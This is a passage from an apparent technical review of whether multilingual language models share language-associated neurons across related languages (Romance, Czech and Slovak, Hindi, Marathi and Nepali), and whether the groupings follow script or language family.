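Raw counts of shared neurons can be misleading when the sets differ in size. If Spanish shared 150 neurons with each of its three relatives, the Jaccard overlap would be 36.0% with French, 32.8% with Portuguese and 30.9% with Italian. French would come first only because it has the smallest set. A difference of a few neurons between two cells of an overlap matrix is therefore weak evidence of which pair is closer.

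The location of the neurons gives a weak reason to expect less sharing among the Romance languages than among the Germanic ones. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the Germanic languages' neurons are distributed similarly across layers, concentrated around layers 24 to 26, while the Romance languages vary more. Two languages can share a neuron only if both have neurons in that layer, so different distributions limit the overlap. But this limit may be loose, because two languages' neurons could differ in a few layers and still coincide in most.

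*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* applied LAPE with the same thresholds to 18 languages, including Portuguese, Italian and French but not Spanish. In the 7B version of SeaLLMs-v3, a model for Southeast Asian languages, it too found neurons that the three Romance languages share. It used FLORES-200 translations of the same sentences, about 30,000 words per language, so differences in topic can't explain the overlap.

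The same analysis found overlap between French and Haitian Creole, which takes most of its vocabulary from French. It also found overlap among Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which it described as surprising. These languages come from different parts of the world and have little in common apart from the Latin script and a small amount of training text. Perhaps some of the model's neurons respond to Latin-script text in languages that were rare in its training data. If so, a language with little training data could show overlap that isn't caused by its relation to other languages, which matters for any future measurement of Catalan or Galician.

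Zhao and colleagues also report more overlap within language families in both Mistral and Vicuna, but their examples are Spanish, French and English. English is Germanic, so "family" would have to mean Indo-European as a whole. They also note that English overlaps relatively little with the other languages. Their result somewhat supports sharing between Spanish and French, but it doesn't show that the Romance languages form a distinct group.

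### Are Spanish and Portuguese the closest pair?

One would expect Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan to share units because their vocabularies are similar. According to Ethnologue, Spanish has a lexical similarity of 89% with Portuguese, 82% with Italian and 75% with French. Spanish and Portuguese also belong to the same subdivision of Romance, which is another reason to expect this.

The neuron studies do not establish this order. Xie and colleagues had no French or Italian in the model where they compared Spanish and Portuguese, and the 18-language study had no Spanish. Tang and colleagues had Spanish and French but no Portuguese. Gurgurov and colleagues had all four languages in one sample, but they describe the Romance languages as a group and do not say which pair is closest. They make the weaker claim that Romance languages share more with each other than with other languages.

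LAPE could exaggerate any lead for Spanish and Portuguese, because it tends to discard neurons that many languages share. Suppose a model has 100 neurons that all four languages use and 50 that only Spanish and Portuguese use. Spanish then shares 150 neurons with Portuguese and 100 with French, a ratio of 1.5. If the entropy cutoff removes half of the four-language neurons and none of the others, the counts fall to 100 and 50, and the ratio rises to 2.

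If all the shared neurons served all four languages equally, the cut would reduce every pair's count by the same number, so in this simple case the bias cannot create a false preference for Portuguese. A ranking that held at both the 1% and 5% settings would be fairly convincing.

### Catalan and Galician

The samples used by Xie and colleagues, by Gurgurov and colleagues, and in the 18-language study include neither Catalan nor Galician. The most relevant evidence comes from an older type of experiment, in which researchers look for the parts of a model that encode a particular grammatical category.

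In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) looked for the units most useful for predicting grammatical categories in 43 languages. They studied m-BERT and two sizes of XLM-R, multilingual models that learn by filling in missing words. Using sentences in which linguists had marked the grammar of each word, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a category such as number (singular or plural) from the output vector of the model's last layer. For each language and category, they picked the 50 entries of that vector that were most useful for the prediction. The paper calls these entries neurons, but each is a position in the whole layer's output, not a feed-forward neuron.

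On average, two languages had about 20% of their 50 entries in common, or 10. The vector in m-BERT has 768 entries, so random sets would share

50 × 50 / 768 ≈ 3.3

or about 6.5%. Overlap was greater within a genus, a grouping of related languages at about the level of Romance or Baltic. It also varied a great deal with the category. In XLM-R-base, 51% of language pairs had a statistically significant overlap for number, 32% for gender and only 7% for mood.

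Stańczak and colleagues included every language that both models support and that had suitable text in Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences. Catalan, Galician, Spanish and Portuguese all appear to meet these conditions, so the within-genus result is probably based in part on Catalan. However, that result is for whole genera and may not hold for every pair of languages within them.

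These experiments come closer than LAPE to showing that languages share a function, because the selected entries have to carry information about number or gender, not just be active. Stańczak and colleagues also tested the probe on new words, by never putting forms of the same word in both the training and the test data. The probe could still have relied on spelling, though. The plural of *casa* is *casas* in Spanish and Portuguese and *cases* in Catalan, and a probe could recognise all three from the final *-s*.

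Languages with more training text also had higher average overlap with the others, a correlation that Stańczak and colleagues describe as very high. Catalan's close relatives should raise its overlap, but it has much less text than Spanish or Portuguese, which should lower it.

The training data for BLOOM, an open model that covers 46 languages, included Catalan, Spanish and Portuguese. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) applied a similar probe to 13 languages in three small versions of BLOOM. In the smallest, with vectors of 1,024 entries, average overlap was 7% for case, 8% for mood and 15% for tense. Two random sets of 50 entries would overlap by about 5%, so case and mood were barely above chance. Number and gender had the highest overlaps.

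These are averages over all pairs, and a Romance pair could be well above them. But Wang and colleagues also tested copies of the model saved during training, and overlap varied so much that relying on any single copy is risky. In the smallest version, overlap almost vanished near the end of training, at step 600,000. In the next larger one, it almost vanished at step 400,000 and then recovered. With almost no overlap on average, the Romance pairs must mostly have lost theirs too, even though the languages are closely related. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in the saved copies could be responsible. Those copies also performed worse in English, so the problem wasn't limited to sharing between languages.

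Model size may also matter. The smallest BLOOM had the highest overlap for most of its training, and XLM-R-base shared more than the larger XLM-R. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that a small model has to reuse its parts across languages because it lacks the capacity for separate ones. If that also holds for feed-forward neurons, a large model could have less overlap between Spanish and Portuguese than a small one, even if it performs better in both languages.

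So Catalan probably shares units with Spanish and Portuguese, especially for number and gender, but there is no good basis for predicting how many. Under LAPE, Afrikaans might be a better guide, as it has far less text than its close relative Dutch. In Llama-3.1-8B, Afrikaans has the larger set of neurons, and its Jaccard overlap with Dutch is 44%. Catalan could likewise have a larger set than Spanish, one that includes many of the Spanish neurons.

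Catalan would also help distinguish the possible reasons for sharing. Both Catalan and Spanish use *va* ("goes") as an auxiliary, but the Catalan *va parlar* means "he spoke", while the Spanish *va a hablar* means "he is going to speak". A unit that responded to *va* in both languages would represent the word's form, while one that responded to *va parlar* and the Spanish past tense *habló*, but not to *va a hablar*, would represent meaning.

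### Basque as a contrast

Basque shares the Latin script, part of its territory and many loanwords with Spanish, but is not related to Spanish or to any other known living language. Sarasua and Saralegi (2025), in *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?* ("Specific neurons for languages in LLMs?"), looked for neurons specific to Basque, Spanish, French and English. A Spanish reader will recognise the loanwords *neurona* and *espezifikoak* (Spanish *específico*) in the title, but not *hizkuntzetarako*, "for languages".

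Sarasua and Saralegi count the neurons of each language but do not report how many any two languages share, so their results do not directly show whether script and loanwords are enough to produce sharing or whether descent matters more. Basque and Spanish should have many neurons in common in the first case, while Spanish should share far more with French than with Basque in the second.

They applied LAPE with the 1% setting to Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-eus-8B, a version of it with additional training on Basque, using a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. Basque had the most neurons in both models and English by far the fewest. The additional training reduced the Basque count by about 17% and raised the counts for the other three languages. Part of that rise may be automatic, because the rule keeps a fixed share of neurons and every place Basque loses can go to another language.

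Basque might have the most neurons because it has no relative in the sample, so LAPE discards fewer of its neurons for being shared. It may also be because the model was trained on little Basque. This second explanation has some direct support, since the count fell when the model had more Basque training, even though the sample of languages was the same for both models.

Turkish is a rough test of the first explanation. Like Basque, it uses the Latin script, is unrelated to Spanish, and has no relative in the sample of Gurgurov and colleagues. In three of their models, it has more neurons than any of the four Romance languages. But in Aya-Expanse-32B, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian have more than Turkish. Having no relatives in the sample is evidently not enough to give a language a larger set of neurons.

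Sarasua and Saralegi also set each language's neurons to zero and measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the Basque, Spanish or French neurons raised perplexity most for that same language. The Spanish neurons therefore can't be interchangeable with either the Basque or the French ones. The test does not show that Basque, which is unrelated to Spanish, is any more separate from it than French, which is related.

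In Llama-eus-8B, switching off the Basque neurons no longer harmed Basque the most. Likewise, switching off the English neurons did not harm English the most in either model. Sarasua and Saralegi hypothesise that when a model specialises in a language, its knowledge of that language spreads over a very large number of neurons, but they say this still needs testing. If they are right, LAPE would miss much of what a model uses for its best languages, and the overlap it finds between two well-trained languages such as Spanish and Portuguese would be only part of what they share.

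## Do Czech and Slovak share units?

Czech and Slovak very probably share units, but no published study appears to report how many. They are the closest pair considered here, so one would expect them to share more units than Spanish and Portuguese do. But studies of language-associated neurons tend to include only one of the two, or neither. Researchers who want a varied sample have little reason to include two languages this similar.

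*Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models* (2023) studied the feed-forward layers of XGLM with parallel sentences in Czech and English. The 43-language sample of Stańczak and colleagues probably includes both Czech and Slovak, but, as with Catalan, they report their result for whole genera and give no figure for the pair.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists one in Llama-3.1-8B with the machine-written description "references to the Czech and Slovak regions or people". If the description is right, the feature should be active on an English article about Prague or Bratislava. It would then represent a topic, and would not be evidence that the model processes the two languages alike. One topic feature could cover both countries because they often come up together, having been one state for most of the twentieth century.

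Other closely related pairs are a better guide. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* found a strong overlap between the neurons for Indonesian and Malay, which, like Czech and Slovak, are mutually intelligible. In the 21-language study by Gurgurov and colleagues, Swedish and Danish share most of their neurons. Czech and Slovak probably overlap in a similar way.

### Slovak in a sample without Czech

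The most detailed neuron data for Slovak come from *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), which aimed to improve models in languages with less training text. The researchers used LAPE to find each language's neurons and then trained only those. They took 100 MB of web text per language and used the 5% setting and activity thresholds from the 21-language study, which all three also worked on.

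The twelve languages are Afrikaans, Welsh, Estonian, Icelandic, Georgian, Lithuanian, Latvian, Macedonian, Maltese, Nepali, Slovak and Slovenian. The Slovak set has 1,940 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, 2,310 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and 1,924 in Aya-Expanse-8B. In Llama, only Georgian and Macedonian have smaller sets than Slovak, and Welsh has the largest, with 6,020 neurons.

Czech is not among the twelve, so in principle all 1,940 of the Llama neurons could be Czech neurons too.

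The closest thing to a measurement is the overlap between Slovak and Slovenian, which Gurgurov and colleagues describe as moderate. If the 5% refers to all feed-forward neurons, there are about 22,938 selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and random sets of the same sizes as the Slovak and Slovenian ones would share

1,940 × 2,046 / 22,938 ≈ 173

neurons, a Jaccard overlap of about 4.5%. A moderate overlap should be well above that. Slovenian is a South Slavic language, whereas Slovak and Czech are both West Slavic, so if sharing increases with closeness at all, Slovak should share more with Czech than with Slovenian. The third Slavic language in the sample, Macedonian, uses Cyrillic, which makes it less useful as a guide to Czech.

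The training experiment gives some idea of what the Slovak neurons do. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has three sets of 4,096 weights, so training 1,940 neurons adjusts 23.8 million weights, or 0.30% of the model. For comparison, Gurgurov and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons on the same Slovak text. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

| Test | Before training | Slovak neurons trained | Random neurons trained |
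|---|---|---|---|
| English to Slovak (FLORES-200) | 16.84 | 19.14 | 18.28 |
| Slovak to English (FLORES-200) | 29.83 | 30.75 | 31.30 |
| English to Slovak (OPUS-100) | 17.21 | 18.24 | 18.55 |
| Slovak to English (OPUS-100) | 23.13 | 26.27 | 27.12 |
| Slovak reading comprehension | 73.67 | 72.89 | 65.56 |
| Slovak topic classification | 40.20 | 46.08 | 33.82 |
| Average of six English benchmarks | 63.09 | 63.64 | 58.38 |

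Training either the Slovak neurons or the random ones improved translation, and training the random neurons gave slightly better results in three of the four translation tests. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the model already used the selected neurons for Slovak. The difference was larger on other tests, where training the random neurons lowered the model's scores by 8 points in Slovak reading comprehension and nearly 5 on the English benchmarks, while training the Slovak neurons left both almost unchanged.

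A likely reason is that the Slovak neurons matter little for English text, so changing them does little harm there. They might still matter a great deal for Czech text, but Gurgurov and colleagues did not test the trained model in Czech. They checked whether training made the model's internal representations of translated sentences more similar across languages, but their nine reference languages included Russian and not Czech.

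The same study released neuron lists for more than 100 languages, very probably including Czech. If the Czech and Slovak lists come from the same run, counting the neurons that appear on both would give the first direct figure for how many the two languages share.

### A model that officially supports only Czech

Cohere, which developed Aya Expanse, lists 23 languages that the model supports, including Czech, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian but not Slovak. If the model was trained on a lot of Czech and very little Slovak, it had little opportunity to develop units for Slovak alone. It would then process Slovak largely with units that had formed for Czech, and many of the 1,924 neurons labelled Slovak would be Czech neurons.

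Training the selected neurons in Aya-Expanse-8B raised the average score for Slovak by only 2.1 points, the smallest gain of the twelve languages, while Maltese gained 21.5. None of the twelve is on Cohere's list of supported languages. Perhaps Slovak had little to gain because the model could already handle it through Czech.

But Slovak also gained 2.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B, and Meta's official list for that model includes neither Czech nor Slovak. The gains are hard to compare exactly because the two models start from different levels, but official support for Czech made no visible difference. Gurgurov and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for small gains, which is that languages with more available text are already well represented in the model. They found a moderate negative correlation between a language's gain and its amount of available text. Slovak has a fair amount of text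 and a very close relative, so its small gain is compatible with both explanations.

We also can't tell from an official language list what was in the training data. Even a developer who collected only Czech web pages would probably end up with some Slovak ones, because the two languages are hard for software to tell apart. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of Slovak web text, tested three language identification programs on CHALIS, a collection of deliberately difficult sentences. Of 36 sentences that are valid only in Slovak, fastText identified 22.2% correctly, Lingua 66.7% and langdetect 69.4%. Programs should do much better on whole web pages, since the median length in the collection is 24 characters. But even a small proportion of Slovak in a Czech corpus can affect a model that trains on billions of words.

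To test whether Slovak depends on Czech units in Aya Expanse, one could select neurons on a sample that contains both languages and count how many of the Slovak neurons also qualify as Czech. A high overlap would be necessary but not sufficient, since a model trained on plenty of Slovak might also show one. A second test would be to select neurons on a sample without Slovak, switch off those assigned to Czech, and measure how much worse the model predicts Slovak. If its predictions worsened nearly as much for Slovak as for Czech, and much more than for Polish, that would be good evidence that the model uses Czech neurons for Slovak.

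Even this wouldn't show that the neurons formed *because of* Czech. Testing that would require training two otherwise identical models, one with Czech and no Slovak and the other with both. Any unit that responds to Slovak in the first model must have formed for something else, most likely Czech. If the second model had many additional units that respond to Slovak but not to Czech, the first model's reliance on Czech units would result from its training data. If it had almost none, the two languages would share their units even when the model has enough text to separate them. Small models would be enough for a first attempt. Nobody appears to have published either the test on Aya Expanse or the controlled comparison.

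### What can separate the two languages

A model that writes both Czech and Slovak correctly can't treat them identically. The reflexive pronoun is *se* in Czech and *sa* in Slovak, so the model has to distinguish the two languages to produce the right one. Other very common words also differ, such as *jsem* and *som* ("I am"), *co* and *čo* ("what"), and *nebo* and *alebo* ("or").

Some letters also occur in only one of the two languages. Czech has *ř*, *ě* and *ů*, and Slovak has *ľ*, *ĺ*, *ŕ*, *ô* and *ä*. However, *ô* also occurs in French and Portuguese, and *ĺ* and *ŕ* are rare even in Slovak. Many sentences contain none of these letters. In the two earlier sentences about politics, *O politice mluví už dlouho* and *O politike hovorí už dlho*, every letter exists in both alphabets, and only the forms of the words differ.

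Some sentences, such as *Mám dobrý plán* ("I have a good plan"), are correct in both Czech and Slovak. The CHALIS collection contains 655 of them, 55.4% of its Czech and Slovak material, but that percentage is a poor guide to ordinary text because the collection consists of hard cases. When a model processes one of these sentences without context, every unit has the same value whichever language the writer intended. The values can differ only if earlier text has indicated the language.

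Earlier text matters because LAPE assigns neurons to languages by how often they fire. A neuron that responded only to *ř*, *ě* and *ů* would fire on far fewer than half of all Czech tokens, so it would miss the thresholds of more than 50% reported for LAPE. A neuron that tracks the language of the text could meet them. Suppose it activates at *ř* or *jsem* and stays active because attention carries that information to later positions. It might then fire on 5% of Slovak tokens and 70% of Czech ones, including many that are spelled the same in Slovak. LAPE would classify it as a Czech neuron and not a Slovak one, but that would tell us very little about whether the model has separate components for Czech grammar.

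Suppose a model has 950 neurons that serve Czech and Slovak equally, 50 that indicate Czech and 50 that indicate Slovak. In a sample with many other languages, LAPE might select all of them. Each language would then have 1,000 neurons, and the Jaccard overlap would be 950 / 1,050, or about 90%. If Czech and Slovak were the only languages in the sample, the 950 shared neurons would have the highest possible entropy, ln 2, so LAPE would select them last. If it selected only 100 neurons, they would be the 100 that indicate one language, and the overlap would be zero. The languages would look completely separate even though each shares 950 of its 1,000 neurons with the other.

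Cleaning the text could distort the result in the same direction. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* found that when all three programs agreed that a CHALIS sentence with only one correct label was Czech, they were right 256 of 257 times. That is reliable enough to build a Czech sample, but the rule finds only about half of the Czech sentences, presumably the ones with the most distinctive letters and words. A sample selected this way would contain too little of the text the two languages share, so the measured overlap between the neurons used for each would probably be too low. Translated test sets would avoid most of this problem.

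The function words could also help show what a shared unit responds to. The reflexive pronoun is *se* in Czech, Slovenian and Spanish, but *sa* in Slovak. A unit that responds to the string *se* should be active in the first three languages but not in Slovak, while one that responds to reflexive pronouns should be active in all four. Such words are useful for comparing languages as similar as Czech and Slovak because their spelling differs slightly while their function is nearly the same.

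## Do Hindi, Marathi and Nepali share units?

Hindi, Marathi and Nepali probably share units in most multilingual models, but no one appears to have published a figure for how many. Most neuron studies include only one language that uses Devanagari, usually Hindi, so a neuron that responds to Devanagari letters in general looks the same as one that responds only to Hindi.

### Hindi and Marathi in one sample

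Verma and colleagues come closest to measuring the overlap. Their romanization experiment used the same sentences translated into eleven languages, including Hindi and Marathi in Devanagari, Bengali in its own script and Urdu in Perso-Arabic script. For neurons, they applied LAPE at the 1% setting. They assigned each SAE feature to every language in which its firing rate was at least 80% of its highest rate. For example, a feature that fires most often in Hindi, on 30% of tokens, would count as shared with Marathi if it fires on at least 24% of Marathi tokens.

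The paper reports significant overlap between languages with the same script, but gives no figure for Hindi and Marathi or for Hindi and Bengali. Only three pairs in the sample fully share a script: Hindi and Marathi, Russian and Bulgarian, and English and Spanish. The general finding therefore probably rests partly on Hindi and Marathi, though it could hold even if their overlap were modest. The code, models and sentences are public, so someone could calculate both figures fairly easily. If Hindi shared far more units with Marathi than with Bengali, which is also Indo-Aryan but uses a different script, that would suggest that script matters.

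Verma and colleagues also tested what some of the Hindi neurons do. In Llama-3-8B, they took the neurons that qualified for Hindi in Devanagari but not in Latin letters, and replaced their values with averages from English text. Perplexity on Hindi rose to 7.7 times its normal level, while doing the same to random neurons left it almost unchanged. Some of the model's output switched to Bengali. When they switched off a different set of Hindi neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, the model wrote the word वर्षीय (*varṣīya*, "years old") as বর্षीय, the first half in Bengali letters and the second half in Devanagari.

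These neurons may tie the output to Devanagari, so that without them the model sometimes switches to a related language in another script. If Marathi depended on the same neurons, the model would be less likely to switch to it. But a switch from Hindi to Marathi is also much harder to notice than a switch to Bengali, and the tests did not measure the effect on Marathi text.

### Hindi neurons or Devanagari neurons?

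In the 21-language study by Gurgurov and colleagues, Hindi has 781 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B at the 1% setting, Chinese has 681 and Tibetan has 1,492, compared with 298 for Spanish. Hindi, Chinese and Tibetan share very few neurons with the languages in Latin script. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex writing systems require dedicated neurons.

The choice of languages could also explain much of the difference. Hindi is the only one of the 21 that uses Devanagari, so a neuron that fires on all Devanagari text and nothing else would get the lowest possible LAPE score. LAPE would probably discard a neuron that fires equally on ten languages in Latin script. Neurons that respond to a whole script can therefore add to the Hindi count but hardly to the Spanish one. Many of the 781 "Hindi" neurons may be just as active on Marathi and Nepali, but the study didn't test this because it used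 no text in either language.

The twelve-language study by Gurgurov and colleagues has the same problem, because Nepali is its only Devanagari language and its only Indo-Aryan one. The study found more overlap between related languages than between unrelated ones, but Nepali has no close relative in the sample. Both studies analysed Llama-3.1-8B, so counting the neurons that appear on both the Hindi and the Nepali list at the 5% setting would give an estimate of the overlap, though only a rough one because LAPE compared Hindi and Nepali with different sets of languages. The lists for more than 100 languages that accompany the twelve-language study would be better, if they include Hindi, Marathi and Nepali.

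LAPE can find "Hindi" neurons even in a model that has seen hardly any Hindi. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied it to ParsBERT, a model trained on Persian. Japanese had the most neurons, Hindi and Russian had a moderate number, and English, French, German and Turkish had few or none. The last four all use the Latin script, while Japanese, Hindi and Russian each use a script that no other language in the group uses. Since ParsBERT can't have learned much Hindi, its Hindi neurons most likely respond to unfamiliar characters. Llama has learned Hindi, so its neurons may well be different, but the label "Hindi neuron" is weak evidence that a neuron is connected to the language itself.

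Descriptions of individual features suggest a mixture. Andrylie and colleagues also studied only one Devanagari language, Hindi. In the lowest layers of Llama 3.2 1B, they found Hindi features for vowel signs, parts of auxiliary verbs and postpositions, which are like prepositions but follow the noun. Features in the middle layers responded to particular verb forms and pronouns, and those in the highest layers responded more often to names of places and organisations.

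Vowel signs belong to the script, so a feature for one of them should be active in all three languages. Verb forms differ more. In the earlier sentences about politics, the last word is हैं (*haĩ*) in Hindi, आहेत (*āhet*) in Marathi and छन् (*chan*) in Nepali. The postposition को (*ko*) marks certain objects in Hindi but means "of" in Nepali, as in राजनीतिको (*rājnītiko*, "of politics"). A feature that responded to this string would be active in both languages even though the string has a different function in each.

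### How models split Devanagari text

Tokenization is another reason to suspect that some Hindi units respond to letters. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) note in *The Latin Substrate* that Llama 2's tokenizer represents Devanagari characters as single tokens, while newer tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, split Devanagari into byte-level pieces.

Computers store text in units called bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three. The table shows the bytes, in hexadecimal, for *bhāṣā* ("language"), which Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all spell the same way. Bengali has the same word but writes it in its own script.

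| Language | Word | Bytes of each character |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Marathi, Nepali | भाषा | E0 A4 AD, E0 A4 BE, E0 A4 B7, E0 A4 BE |
| Bengali | ভাষা | E0 A6 AD, E0 A6 BE, E0 A6 B7, E0 A6 BE |

These bytes are not necessarily tokens, because a byte-level tokenizer joins byte sequences that are frequent in its training text. A token can therefore be a single byte, a character or a whole word. A common Hindi word may be one token while a rarer Marathi word takes several.

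Hindi, Marathi and Nepali have more tokens in common when the tokens are shorter. If every byte were its own token, nearly a third of the tokens in any Devanagari text would be E0, and almost all the others would come from a small set. Even the Hindi and Bengali spellings of *bhāṣā*, which are in different scripts, would differ only in the second byte of each character. Real tokenizers join many of these bytes, so the overlap between scripts should be smaller in practice.

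Short pieces matter for LAPE because a neuron must fire on many of a language's tokens to qualify, and a vowel sign or part of a character contains almost nothing specific to Hindi. A neuron could still fire on most Hindi tokens if it responded to Devanagari in general, in which case it should be about as active on Marathi and Nepali. It could also do so if it tracked the language of the text, like the Czech neuron imagined earlier, in which case it should be much less active on the other two. Both explanations are inferences from how the models process text, and the published counts are consistent with either.

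### Running other languages through the Hindi neurons

A simple test would be to run Marathi and Nepali translations of the same sentences through Llama-3.1-8B and record how often each of its 781 Hindi neurons fires. For comparison, the test would include Bengali, a related language in another script, and Bodo, an unrelated Sino-Tibetan language of northeastern India that also uses Devanagari. The table gives the expected results for four kinds of neuron.

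| The neuron responds to | Marathi and Nepali | Bengali | Bodo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Indo-Aryan grammar or vocabulary in any script | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Words that Hindi, Marathi and Nepali spell alike | Active | Inactive | Mostly inactive |
| Hindi only | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

Comparing firing rates would be better than counting the neurons that pass the threshold, because a neuron just below the threshold for Marathi would not count as shared.

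Testing the 781 neurons on Marathi and Nepali alone would show whether they are specific to Hindi, but not what they respond to, because the three languages share grammar as well as a script. Sannigrahi and Bawden note that all three usually put the verb last and have split ergativity, which means that the subject of a transitive verb takes a special marking only in some contexts, such as certain past tenses. A neuron that responds to one of these patterns could be active in all three languages without responding to Devanagari.

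### Evidence from other parts of the model

The most direct experiment with Marathi concerns attention heads, the components that work in parallel within an attention step. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues looked for heads in Llama-3.1-8B that determine the script of the output. They gave the model Hindi prompts in Latin letters and replaced the output of certain heads with what those heads produce for the same prompt in Devanagari. When they replaced five heads throughout the answer, the model switched to Devanagari on all 70 prompts. Replacing five random heads never had this effect.

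Heads found on Hindi or Arabic were then tested in five other languages, including Marathi, and could switch the script in most of them. This suggests that Hindi and Marathi use some of the same heads to choose a script. But the heads found on Hindi overlap heavily with those found on Arabic, so the result is not evidence of a special connection between languages that use Devanagari.

Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-TunedLens*, studied Hindi, Marathi and Nepali together in Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages. To see what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, they trained a transformation for each layer that turns its output *h* into *Mh* + *b*, then passed the result to the part of the model that chooses the next token. They trained these transformations on text in eleven languages and compared the results with a simpler method that skips the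 transformation.

In layers 1 to 4, Bengali, Nepali and Hindi benefited most, with predictions that matched the model's final choice 4 to 6 percentage points more often. If script determined the pattern, we would expect Marathi in this group instead of Bengali. But the differences are small, and they concern how easily one can read a prediction from a layer. Two languages could give similar results without sharing any units.

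There is better evidence that Hindi and Bengali share something despite their different scripts. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) trained separate copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu into English. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Training on Hindi raised the Bengali score from 14.97 to 17.93, and training on Bengali raised the Hindi score from 18.75 to 25.13. Training on either language lowered the scores for Tamil and Telugu, which belong to the unrelated Dravidian family.

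Relatedness can't be the whole explanation, because Tamil and Telugu are both Dravidian languages, yet training on either one lowered the score on the other. The original model was much worse at both, so there may have been less for the training to build on. Gain and colleagues also found that the separately trained models activate largely the same neurons, but this is weak evidence of sharing between languages, because the models all started from the same one. The experiment did not include Marathi, but if training on Hindi helps Bengali, it would probably help Marathi too, since Marathi is related to Hindi and also shares its script.

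*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) included Hindi and Marathi, but it selected neurons by their response to questions about culture, not by language. Switching off the Hindi group's neurons lowered accuracy on that group's questions by 2 points, while switching off the Marathi group's neurons raised accuracy on its questions by 4 points. These effects are small and inconsistent, so they are weak evidence of whether the two languages share units.

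### Does Marathi or Nepali text run on Hindi units?

Meta lists Hindi among the languages that Llama 3.2 supports, but not Marathi, Nepali or Bengali. The model can still translate some Marathi. It may have learned this from Marathi text in its training data, or it may process Marathi partly with units it learned from Hindi text.

Verma and colleagues measured how well four models translate into English. The table gives the models' BERTScores for text in its normal script. BERTScore compares a translation with a reference by meaning more than by exact wording, and higher scores are better.

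| Model | Hindi | Marathi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Bengali is a useful comparison because it is related to Hindi but cannot use units that respond only to Devanagari. It has 272 million native speakers and Marathi has 99 million, according to Sannigrahi and Bawden, so models probably have more Bengali text to learn from. Yet Marathi does better than Bengali in the smallest model and about as well in the others. This could be because Hindi units help with Marathi, or because the training data contains more Marathi than the number of speakers suggests.

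The claim that Nepali shares units with Hindi rests almost entirely on inference. Cohere's list of supported languages for Aya Expanse includes Hindi but not Nepali, so Nepali, like Slovak, is an unsupported language with a supported relative in the same script. Nepali is less similar to Hindi than Slovak is to Czech, so fewer of the Hindi units may be useful for it. My best guess is that models that support Hindi but not Nepali process Nepali letters and shared words largely with Hindi units, but use those units less for Nepali verb endings.

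 The test described above would check this directly, since Hindi units that respond to letters or shared words should also fire on Nepali text.

BLOOM would be a useful comparison because it was trained on all three languages, although on much more Hindi than Marathi or Nepali. If BLOOM had many neurons that respond to Nepali but not to Hindi, and Aya Expanse had almost none, then Aya Expanse would probably be using Hindi units to process Nepali because it was trained on too little Nepali text.

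## Do the groupings follow script or language family?

Script and language family probably both matter, but for different units. Most of the units that LAPE associates with Hindi lose that association when the same sentences are written in Latin letters. The minority that keep it carry more information about a language's family than the others do. In some models, related languages also share units even though their scripts differ.

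The languages within each of the Romance, Slavic and Indo-Aryan groups share both a branch and a script, so separating the effects of family and script requires pairs that share only one. Arabic and Hebrew are both Semitic but have different alphabets, while Turkish and Spanish share an alphabet but no known ancestor. Arabic and Hebrew should share more units than Turkish and Spanish if units follow family, and fewer if they follow script.

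### Pairs that separate script from family

Few studies report overlaps for such pairs. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, report them for four pairs in Llama-3-8B. They looked for neurons that move activations from a language-specific region towards a region shared by all languages, and for neurons that move them back towards the output language. The table gives the overlap for each type of neuron, in that order.

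| Related? | Same script? | Pair | Overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Swedish–Danish | 51.7% | *Language Arithmetics* |
| Yes | Yes | Dutch–Afrikaans | 44% | *Language Arithmetics* |
| Yes | Yes | Indonesian–Malay | Strong, no figure | *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* |
| Yes | No | Arabic–Hebrew | High on a heat map | Tan and colleagues |
| Yes | No | Hindi–Urdu | No figure | – |
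| Distantly | Yes | Dutch–Italian | 75% / 51% | Tezuka and Inoue |
| No | Yes | Spanish–Finnish | No obvious similarity, no figure | Xie and colleagues |
| No | Partly | Chinese–Japanese | About 25%, or 1.4% | Tang and colleagues; Kojima and colleagues |
| Not proven | No | Japanese–Korean | 51% / 37% | Tezuka and Inoue |
| No | No | Japanese–Italian | 41% / 26% | Tezuka and Inoue |
| No | No | Japanese–Dutch | 39% / 23% | Tezuka and Inoue |

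The Chinese–Japanese figures are shares of the neurons found, and the other percentages are Jaccard overlaps. Only figures from the same study are comparable, so the figures near 51% for both Dutch–Italian and Swedish–Danish don't mean that the two pairs are equally close.

There seems to be no overlap figure for Turkish or Vietnamese with any European language, so Finnish has to stand in for them. Xie and colleagues' Finnish comparison suggests that a shared script is not enough to make languages group together, but it relies on plots rather than a measured overlap.

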